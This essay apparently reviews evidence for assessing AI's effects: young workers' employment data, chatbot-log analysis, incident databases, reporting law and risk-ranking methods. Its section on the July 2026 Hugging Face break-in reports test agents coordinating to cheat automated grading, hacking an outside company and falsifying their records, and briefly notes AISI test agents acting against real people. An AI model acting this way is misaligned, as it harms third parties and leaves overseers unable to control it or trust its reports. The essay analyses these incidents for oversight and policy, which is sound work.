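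Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, applied this approach to records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could in principle take over or speed up.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to those three, young workers' employment in the exposed groups fell by about 19% (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers had no comparable gap, which makes it less likely that the exposed occupations were simply declining.

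The 19% figure is the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. The gap would have been 11% if employment in the less exposed occupations had stayed flat. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Across all ages, employment in these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

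The gap grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The headline figures could suggest a rise of 6 points, because the researchers first reported a 13% decline. However, that figure and the 16% that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in November 2025 came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. The 15% and 19% figures are simpler comparisons without that adjustment.

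Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give reasons for caution. Young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a 95% interval from 19 points lower to 3 points higher.

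This is a serious weakness, though it has two possible explanations. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at the work graduates do. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The gap was also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

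#### Four countries, four comparisons

Studies elsewhere reached different conclusions, partly because they made different comparisons. The UN Panel contrasted the American study with a Danish one, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, linked the answers to official employment records, and compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. They found effects near zero.

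In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

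The French and American results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 young people and hires 200 a year to replace those who leave. If hiring falls by 10%, to 180, headcount is down only 2% after a year. A study of hiring would therefore detect the change well before a study of headcount.

The Canadian result points to a general slowdown. When employers hire fewer people overall, young people suffer most because they are the ones looking for a first job. The American researchers found that hiring had slowed since 2022 across all ages and levels of exposure, but that among young workers it had slowed more in exposed occupations. A similar difference may exist in Canada but be too small to detect.

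The Danish result is the hardest to dismiss because Humlum and Vestergaard had evidence of who used AI, while the American researchers could only estimate who might be able to use it. But firms that encourage AI use may be growing faster for unrelated reasons, which would hide any jobs that AI replaced. Other firms may hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work later, even if nobody there uses it yet. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before much of the recent improvement in AI agents.

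The difference may still come from labour-market institutions, as the UN Panel suggested. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers found effects on young people's hiring in the United Kingdom similar to those in the United States. Danish researchers could test the institutional explanation by repeating the American comparison with Danish register data over the same months.

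#### Why the years before 2022 matter

A series that starts with ChatGPT's release can't show whether employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging. If young people's employment in exposed occupations had been falling behind by 3% a year since 2018 for reasons unrelated to AI, a series that began in November 2022 would show a gap of about 10% by June 2026. Readers would probably attribute that gap to chatbots.

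Brynjolfsson and colleagues could examine this because they also had data from a set of firms going back to January 2018. The exposed and unexposed occupations diverged around the Covid-19 pandemic, but by November 2022 their relative position was roughly what it had been before the pandemic. The later fall therefore took the exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic level. This is better evidence than a series starting in 2022 could give, although nearly five unusual years is still a short history for a labour market.

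Most statistics about AI itself have no earlier record for comparison. Surveys could not measure how often people used ChatGPT at work, for example, before its release in 2022. Statisticians can still use older payroll records, exam results and electricity bills to measure the outcomes AI might change. An assessment that publishes a new series on AI should include this earlier data alongside it.

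### What chatbot conversations can show

Conversation logs come closest to a direct record of use, but they contain people's medical worries, business plans and family quarrels. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described one way to study them in *Clio*, a paper about a system at Anthropic that works roughly as follows:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other personal details.
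2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a short description, such as "help with job applications".
4. The system drops groups with too few users, whose descriptions might identify somebody, and a model checks the rest for private information.

Analysts can then see how common each kind of use is without reading anyone's conversation, but dropping small groups also removes rare uses. If 50 people out of 100 million asked for help with a poison, their requests might not appear in the statistics. These logs are therefore better for measuring ordinary use than dangerous misuse.

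Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, which matches conversations with its Claude models to the tasks of particular occupations. It separates conversations in which Claude does a task for the user from those in which the user and Claude work on it together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the index with the payroll data. Young people's employment had fallen in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, but not where people mostly worked with it. This is their best evidence that AI contributed to the gap, because there is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would produce that pattern.

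The index is still a weak basis for tracking AI use over the long term. It covers one company's customers, and Claude itself classifies the conversations. The March 2025 release covered only people who used Anthropic's app, whereas later releases also include requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. For example, if Claude did the whole task in 45% of app conversations and 75% of software requests, and the two were equally common, adding the software requests would raise the overall share from 45% to 60% without any change in how people use AI.

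The UN Panel says that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, but the research it cites examined a single chatbot. The figure may not apply to chatbots in general, because people may well take different questions to a general assistant, a coding tool and a companion app.

Only AI developers hold the conversation logs, and they have no common standard for analysing them. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't see what they do with it. A household survey can cover these users, though people forget what they did or prefer not to say. For closed models, developers could apply one agreed set of categories to the same week of conversations each year and let an outside statistician check the work. They would need to publish the number of people in each category by country and language, along with the model and instructions used to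 sort the conversations.

### Countries missing from the evidence

Payroll records leave out informal workers, such as farmers who sell by the roadside or drivers who take cash. The UN Panel warns that policy based on the present economic evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It cites research by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank on Latin America, where exposure to generative AI is concentrated among urban, educated workers in formal jobs. This suggests that AI may have less direct effect on informal workers for now, but the research only estimates exposure, and nobody has measured the effect itself in nearly as much detail as in the United States.

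English-language evidence has a similar bias. Researchers who study an American chatbot's logs learn most about people who already find it useful, and little about someone who tried it once in Tigrinya and gave up, or about the quarter of the world's population that is still offline.

Countries where few people use AI have the advantage that they can still record a baseline before its use becomes widespread. By the time of the 2026 payroll study, close to half of American workers had adopted AI, and it was too late to measure their working lives without it. A country with low adoption could start recording this year, and the data would be useful even if AI spread there much more slowly than people expect.

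The UN Panel wants governments to update national statistics and developers to give statisticians more access, but it does not list what every country should measure. Governments could collect a minimum set of measures mainly through systems they already have. Household surveys could ask whether people had used AI in the past week, for what, and in which language. Labour-force surveys, which can include informal workers, could provide employment and recent hiring by age and occupation, along with figures for earlier years. Business surveys could ask when a firm began to use AI and for which tasks. Company announcements would be a less reliable source, because the UN Panel found that firms exaggerate their use of AI and publicly blame it for layoffs that may have other causes.

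Grid operators could report electricity use by large data centres, and customs offices could record imports of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already combines import data with data on domestic production to estimate where chips are. Each country would also need each large developer to report its number of weekly users, using one shared definition, and an outside source of test scores for leading models in the country's main languages.

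Even with this modest set, some countries could not repeat the American employment study. A survey of 2,000 randomly chosen people can measure the share who use AI to within about 2 percentage points. If only 40 of them are young workers in exposed occupations, the margin for that group is about 15 points, which is about the size of the gap in the American study. Tax or social-security records would cover many more people where they exist. Elsewhere, neighbouring countries could ask the same questions in the same months and pool their answers.

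## Incident reports and investigations

Surveys and payroll records can show how many people use AI, but they rarely capture cases where it harms someone. An assessment has to rely on incident reports for brief accounts of many such cases, and on investigations for a detailed account of a single case.

### How the databases work

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or certain other legal rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

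The cases come from news articles. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then sort each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard even if its summary described an incident. Another model then merges the event with any similar one already on the list.

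The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, which would be about 3,700 or 11,000 a year. It also switched from older software to language models in November 2024 and began reclassifying the earlier cases, because otherwise the change of software could produce an apparent trend across that date.

The monitor can also count one event several times. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has its own entry. A September entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers the break-in again, along with a different attack. A third, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is about a company reorganisation and mentions the break-in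 as background.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that volunteers submit and editors check. A language model sorts each case by type of risk, severity of harm and cause. The causal categories cover whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intended, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. An analyst can use them to distinguish a fraudster who used a chatbot from a chatbot that malfunctioned. But most of the underlying reports again come from the news, so both databases over-represent the countries and industries that journalists cover.

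These databases are useful for finding cases and following public attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. It finds that coverage of some themes is growing, coverage of others is shrinking, and the rest are covered in bursts.

### The duty to report

Journalists can't report an incident that a company keeps to itself. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two late disclosures. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only when a newspaper asked for comment.

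The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the reporting deadline is generally 15 days, or 10 if someone has died.

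This duty goes beyond a news database because companies have to look for incidents that no journalist knows about, and officials can demand more detail. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

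Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may escape the duty. Fischer and Presta think the case arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. According to cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the Act also excludes tests run before a model goes on the market. The most demanding tests of dangerous abilities usually happen at that stage. In aviation, by contrast, independent accident investigators also cover test flights.

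The OECD's software classified the break-in as an incident in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), on the grounds that it had disrupted critical infrastructure, one of the harms that Fischer and Presta say did not occur. Although the two definitions use almost the same words, an assessor can't assume that a case in one record would count in the other.

American law is even narrower. California gives leading developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition of such an incident, which is essentially the same in all three states. An official count could therefore be zero even in a year when newspapers reported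 many escapes.

### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users report harm in one year, and 200 of its 30 million users do the next. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 to 6.7 per million users. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the chatbot needs the rate, and a health service that has to treat the people harmed needs the count.

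The number of reports also depends on what share of harmed users report. If one in ten reports this year and one in five next year, the number of reports will double even if the number of harmed users stays the same.

The OECD notes on the front page of its incident monitor that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because that share is measured against news coverage, it could fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI systems were hurting more people.

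#### Software flaws and cyberattacks

Mozilla used to fix 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser. In April 2026, with AI models helping to search the code, it fixed 423, at least 14 times as many. The number rose because more flaws were found, not because the browser had become less secure. Most of these flaws may never have harmed anyone, and each fix made the browser safer.

A better baseline would estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same code separately. One finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the flaws the first team found, so its 80 are probably about a fifth of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 400. The true total is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

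Breach reports come closer to measuring harm. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. The number of organisations in Japan can hardly have changed in six months, so reports per organisation must have risen about as much.

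The cause of the rise is less certain. One break-in at a supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports, and AI's role in many of the breaches is still only suspected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). This makes it less likely that the Japanese figures come only from a change in reporting. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

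### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software by launching tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. Some tasks were impossible because the benchmark's designers had unintentionally included weaknesses that nobody could exploit.

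Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages and began working together on ways to cheat the automatic marking. On 11 July, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face cut them off two days later. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited, reporting that the intruders had accessed several login credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models.

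#### What METR established

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

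The agents' apparent aim was more to learn how the marking worked than to steal answers. They could already produce the required answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the marking software would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. At least one judged it malicious and refused.

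Some agents also tried to disguise what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records. These all appeared to be small trials, though METR could have missed better disguises. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their records, or about 50% under looser criteria.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends even more on the choice of denominator. The table uses 20,000 as the minimum for "tens of thousands."

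| Group of agents | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active there that had joined at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

Both figures describe the same weekend, but the low one could reassure a reader and the high one could alarm them. Most of the agents never found the message board, so nobody knows how many of them would have joined. The 700 attackers also influenced one another, so statistically they are much closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

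METR's investigation was more independent than a company's own report, but OpenAI set its limits. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May and further break-ins to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

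The three researchers had too much evidence to read, so they relied heavily on AI to search it. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test. METR says these AI assistants were often unreliable. The researchers also could not run the unreleased model that led the attack, so they could not test how it would have behaved if given a different task.

#### The UN Panel's reading

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on METR's report, the two companies' disclosures and wider research for its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The Panel treats the break-in as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. At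 Hugging Face, people failed to constrain the agents for several days but eventually stopped them.

Researchers had warned that people could lose control of an AI system if three conditions held at once: its goal is misaligned, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The victim was real, but the agents were in a developer's internal test with the usual protections removed. The case is stronger evidence than the staged deception experiments the Panel had cited before, because nobody designed this test to provoke a break-in, but it is weaker evidence about the products people use.

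#### The case for ordinary negligence

Several critics blame OpenAI's security rather than its models. Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that the agents did the kind of hacking the test was for, and that OpenAI had been sloppy about containing them. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's 37-page report. The message boards in training since May gave OpenAI two months to notice the problem, which may support this view.

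Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes every legitimate way to reach it and enforces few rules. They want the law to hold the company liable, and they fear that talk of misalignment shifts the blame to its software. They also object to reading an agent's written reasoning as evidence of a motive, because a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and the conversation so far.

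This last objection weakens only METR's account of why the agents attacked, because investigators can count the messages and trace the break-in without assuming that the software has a mind. Newport's point explains only how the agents were able to break in. Tucker and colleagues better explain why the agents went after a company outside the test, and their account is close to what OpenAI itself found. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that may have been impossible and a very large budget of time and computing.

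The Panel accepts much of the criticism. It calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. But it is more concerned by the possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better containment would stop this kind of break-in only until agents learned to get around it. The brief also discusses liability, but notes that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care.

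The two readings are compatible, since the Panel's own account requires a permissive environment as well as a misaligned goal. But they imply different ways to prevent the next case, and METR's investigation can't settle which is right because it covered neither the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards nor how the behaviour arose in training. Researchers could help settle this by giving the same models solvable and impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment and counting the attempts to get out. Many attempts on solvable tasks would point to training as the cause. If nearly all the attempts came on impossible tasks, better test design would remove most of the problem.

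### Deaths linked to chatbots

Some chatbot cases involve far worse harm than the harm at Hugging Face, and its cause is harder to prove. UN News' *AI explained* lists mental health crises, including suicide, among the harms in the Panel's preliminary report. Several families have sued AI companies after relatives who had talked at length with a chatbot died by suicide.

A person's use of a chatbot before suicide is not evidence that the chatbot contributed. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, we would expect about 90,000 suicides a year among the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT each week, even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots might make some suicides more likely and prevent others, and a list of deaths can't show the net effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations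 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This rate measures how common distress is among users, not how often the chatbot causes harm.

Courts consider a narrower question, whether a product contributed to a particular death, and they can order a company to hand over the conversations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida alleged that a companion chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered the evidence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old made similar claims about ChatGPT, and OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused his death.

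An assessment should therefore label each such case as an allegation, a settlement or a finding, and update the label as the courts decide. Even a finding against a company would establish the cause of only one death. To learn whether chatbots raise or lower the risk overall, researchers would have to compare similar people who use them in different ways, using health records from before and after that use.

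### From one case to a frequency

One well-investigated incident can prove that something is possible, here that AI agents can work together to break into an outside company without a person directing them. A good investigation can also show how it happened, which in this case involved impossible tasks, a shared message channel, missing safeguards and a great deal of computing time. It cannot show how often this happens, because it starts from a failure and does not count the tests that ended without one.

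A British investigation provides something closer to a frequency. In July 2026, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. This happened in ten of 122 runs, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. That is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. But AISI had set up the models to show their maximum ability, and it investigated this test because staff had noticed unusual data transfers, so the rate across all its tests could be much lower. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

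Investigators need to publish such denominators even when the number of known cases is large. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). Later that month, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The jump from six to tens of thousands is weak evidence of how the models' behaviour changed, because the companies were also searching much harder and may have been counting milder cases.

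Suppose a developer checks 10,000 of its one million agent runs and finds five break-in attempts, a rate of 0.05%. The next year it has another million runs, checks them all and finds 400 attempts. The count has risen 80-fold even though the rate has fallen to 0.04%. Readers can tell whether attempts became more common only if the developer publishes how many runs it checked, how it chose them and what it counted as an attempt.

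## Choosing the priority risks

Researchers have described far more AI risks than an assessment can track. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, holds about 1,600, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). For its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose "some of the most pressing ones" but did not explain what made them pressing.

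Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who wrote the Global Observatory article and had led research for the UN's advisory body on AI, wants the Panel to use a method it can repeat each year so that governments can check whether their policies are reducing the risks. If the Panel ranked cyberattack third in 2027 and first in 2029, readers would need published criteria from both years to tell whether the danger had grown or the members had judged it by different standards.

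### How the IPCC picks key risks

The IPCC's authors call a climate risk "key" if it could become severe. O’Neill, van Aalst and colleagues (2022), in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, give four criteria for judging severity:

- The size of the harm, which includes how many people it would affect and how badly, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it could set off further harm elsewhere.
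- The likelihood of the harm.
- Its timing. A risk is more serious if the harm would come soon, grow quickly or persist.
- People's ability to respond, by preventing the harm, avoiding it or coping with it.

They did not judge how important the threatened thing is, although the previous IPCC assessment had used importance as a criterion. Importance depends on values, and people differ widely in how much they value a historic building, or the privacy that AI threatens.

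The IPCC sets no fixed weights for the criteria, so each author team decides how much each one counts. The table shows how much the weights can matter. It scores three AI risks from 1 to 5 (most serious) and treats persistence as a separate criterion. The scores are only illustrative.

| | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Likelihood | 5 | 1 | 4 |
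| Timing | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Persistence | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Difficulty of responding | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total with equal weights | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Total with likelihood and timing doubled | 28 | 20 | 27 |
| Total with size and persistence doubled | 23 | 27 | 26 |

Each risk ranks first under one set of weights, even though the scores stay the same. A minister planning for the next two years would probably choose the second set, and one worried about irreversible harm would choose the third. If the UN Panel published its scores, governments could apply their own weights.

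O'Neill and colleagues also state the conditions under which each climate risk becomes severe. They found that severe risks to particular places or groups require high vulnerability or weak adaptation, but not always high warming. AI risks may be similar, since criminals with an old voice-cloning model could do a lot of damage where banks have poor checks. An AI assessment should therefore state such conditions too.

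The IPCC counts 127 key risks in its latest climate assessment. To group them, half of one chapter's authors first sorted the risks independently. All of the chapter's authors then compared the results, consulted about 20 colleagues from other chapters, and settled on eight groups. The UN Panel could do the same with its 40 members. If it published the independent versions, readers could see how much the members disagreed before they talked to each other.

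### What experts worry about

In May 2024 the UN surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries for its advisory body. It asked how concerned they were that harm in each of 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* gives the share who were concerned or very concerned. The six highest were:

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
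|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% |
| States' use of AI against individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |

Twelve of the 14 areas each concerned at least half of the experts. The two exceptions were AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, including loss of human control, and unintended interactions between AI systems.

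The order of the top four is uncertain. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and this sample was not random. The UN started with its own contacts and then invited more people from regions often left out of such discussions. Half of the respondents still came from the UN's Western group, which covers Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. Americans made up 21% of the sample and Chinese experts 4%.

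Experts from the Western group worried most about information integrity, rating it 4.28 out of 5 and armed conflict 4.03. Experts from elsewhere put armed conflict first, at 4.20, and gave information integrity 4.13. The Western group made up 50% of the sample but has just over a tenth of the world's population. If its share of the sample had been below about 22%, armed conflict would have had the highest average.

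Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas. They ranked discrimination third, with an average of 4.21, while men ranked it sixth, at 3.61. Technical background does not explain women's greater overall concern, because the gap appeared both among people who had trained or developed AI and among those who had not.

The survey also doesn't reliably measure the size of a harm. The question was about harm getting worse, so an expert who thought a problem was terrible but stable could truthfully answer "not concerned". The 18-month horizon gave little weight to slow or distant risks.

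#### The Delphi study

In late 2025, researchers at MIT used a Delphi study to ask experts about the size and probability of risks from AI. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements separately over several rounds and can revise them after seeing how the group answered. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results from 272 experts, who rated 24 risks anonymously in three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a well-known colleague. The experts came from 37 countries, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, and MIT Sloan reports that they included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists.

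The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. Under "pragmatic mitigation", which MIT Sloan explains as organisations making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power.

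The definition of "catastrophic" makes these results hard to use, because two risks with the same 10% probability could differ enormously in severity. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the researchers' summary, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Over five years, a 10% chance of a million deaths is equivalent to an average of 20,000 deaths a year, while a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is equivalent to an average of $2 billion a year, which a large economy could absorb.

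The financial threshold may help explain why environmental harm and unemployment ranked so high here, when both were among the four areas of least concern in the UN's 2024 survey. A global rise in unemployment could easily cost $100 billion without killing many people.

It's also unclear how likely the experts thought at least one catastrophe was by 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all described the same possible disaster, it could be as low as 10%. A group average can also hide disagreement, since 13% could mean that everybody chose 13%, or that half chose 1% and half chose 25%.

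The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but the study did not include the public's views. The experts put most of the responsibility for reducing the risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The UN's advisory body had wanted assessments to start with who is vulnerable. Of the 188 people who gave usable answers to its survey question about who might be harmed, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities, according to the United Nations.

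Both groups of experts answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Delphi results page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions AI systems pursuing unintended goals, but that risk is not among the five that stayed above 10% with mitigation. The researchers could find out whether the break-in changed many minds by asking the same people the same questions in 2027.

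#### Economic forecasts

The UN Panel also cites an exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) forecast American productivity growth. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was growth of 1.2% a year, or 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. The Panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution in its main text but as total productivity growth in a footnote. These are very different forecasts, since productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI.

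Most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same rate of progress in AI. They differed mainly over how labour markets would adjust to that progress, so better benchmarks will do little to reduce the disagreement between such forecasts.

Other forecasts in the Panel's report are even further apart. One conservative forecast is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply, and workers' share of national income drops from about 60% towards zero.

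### Three ways of sorting risks

The UN Panel sorts its findings by subject into the seven domains of its working groups. Cyberattack, loss of control and environmental damage all fall in one domain, while harm to children falls in another.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks mainly by how they arise, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, malfunctions include loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and Bengio and colleagues had full control over its content.

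The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that developers of the most advanced models have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. These developers must also look for other serious risks from their models.

The three schemes classify a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager differently. The UN Panel discusses such cases under both sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) and child safety. The Safety Report's scheme treats the case as a malfunction, though it also bears on human autonomy. The case doesn't clearly match any of the EU code's four named risks, so a developer would have to identify the risk on its own. Counts of cases by category would therefore depend on which scheme was used.

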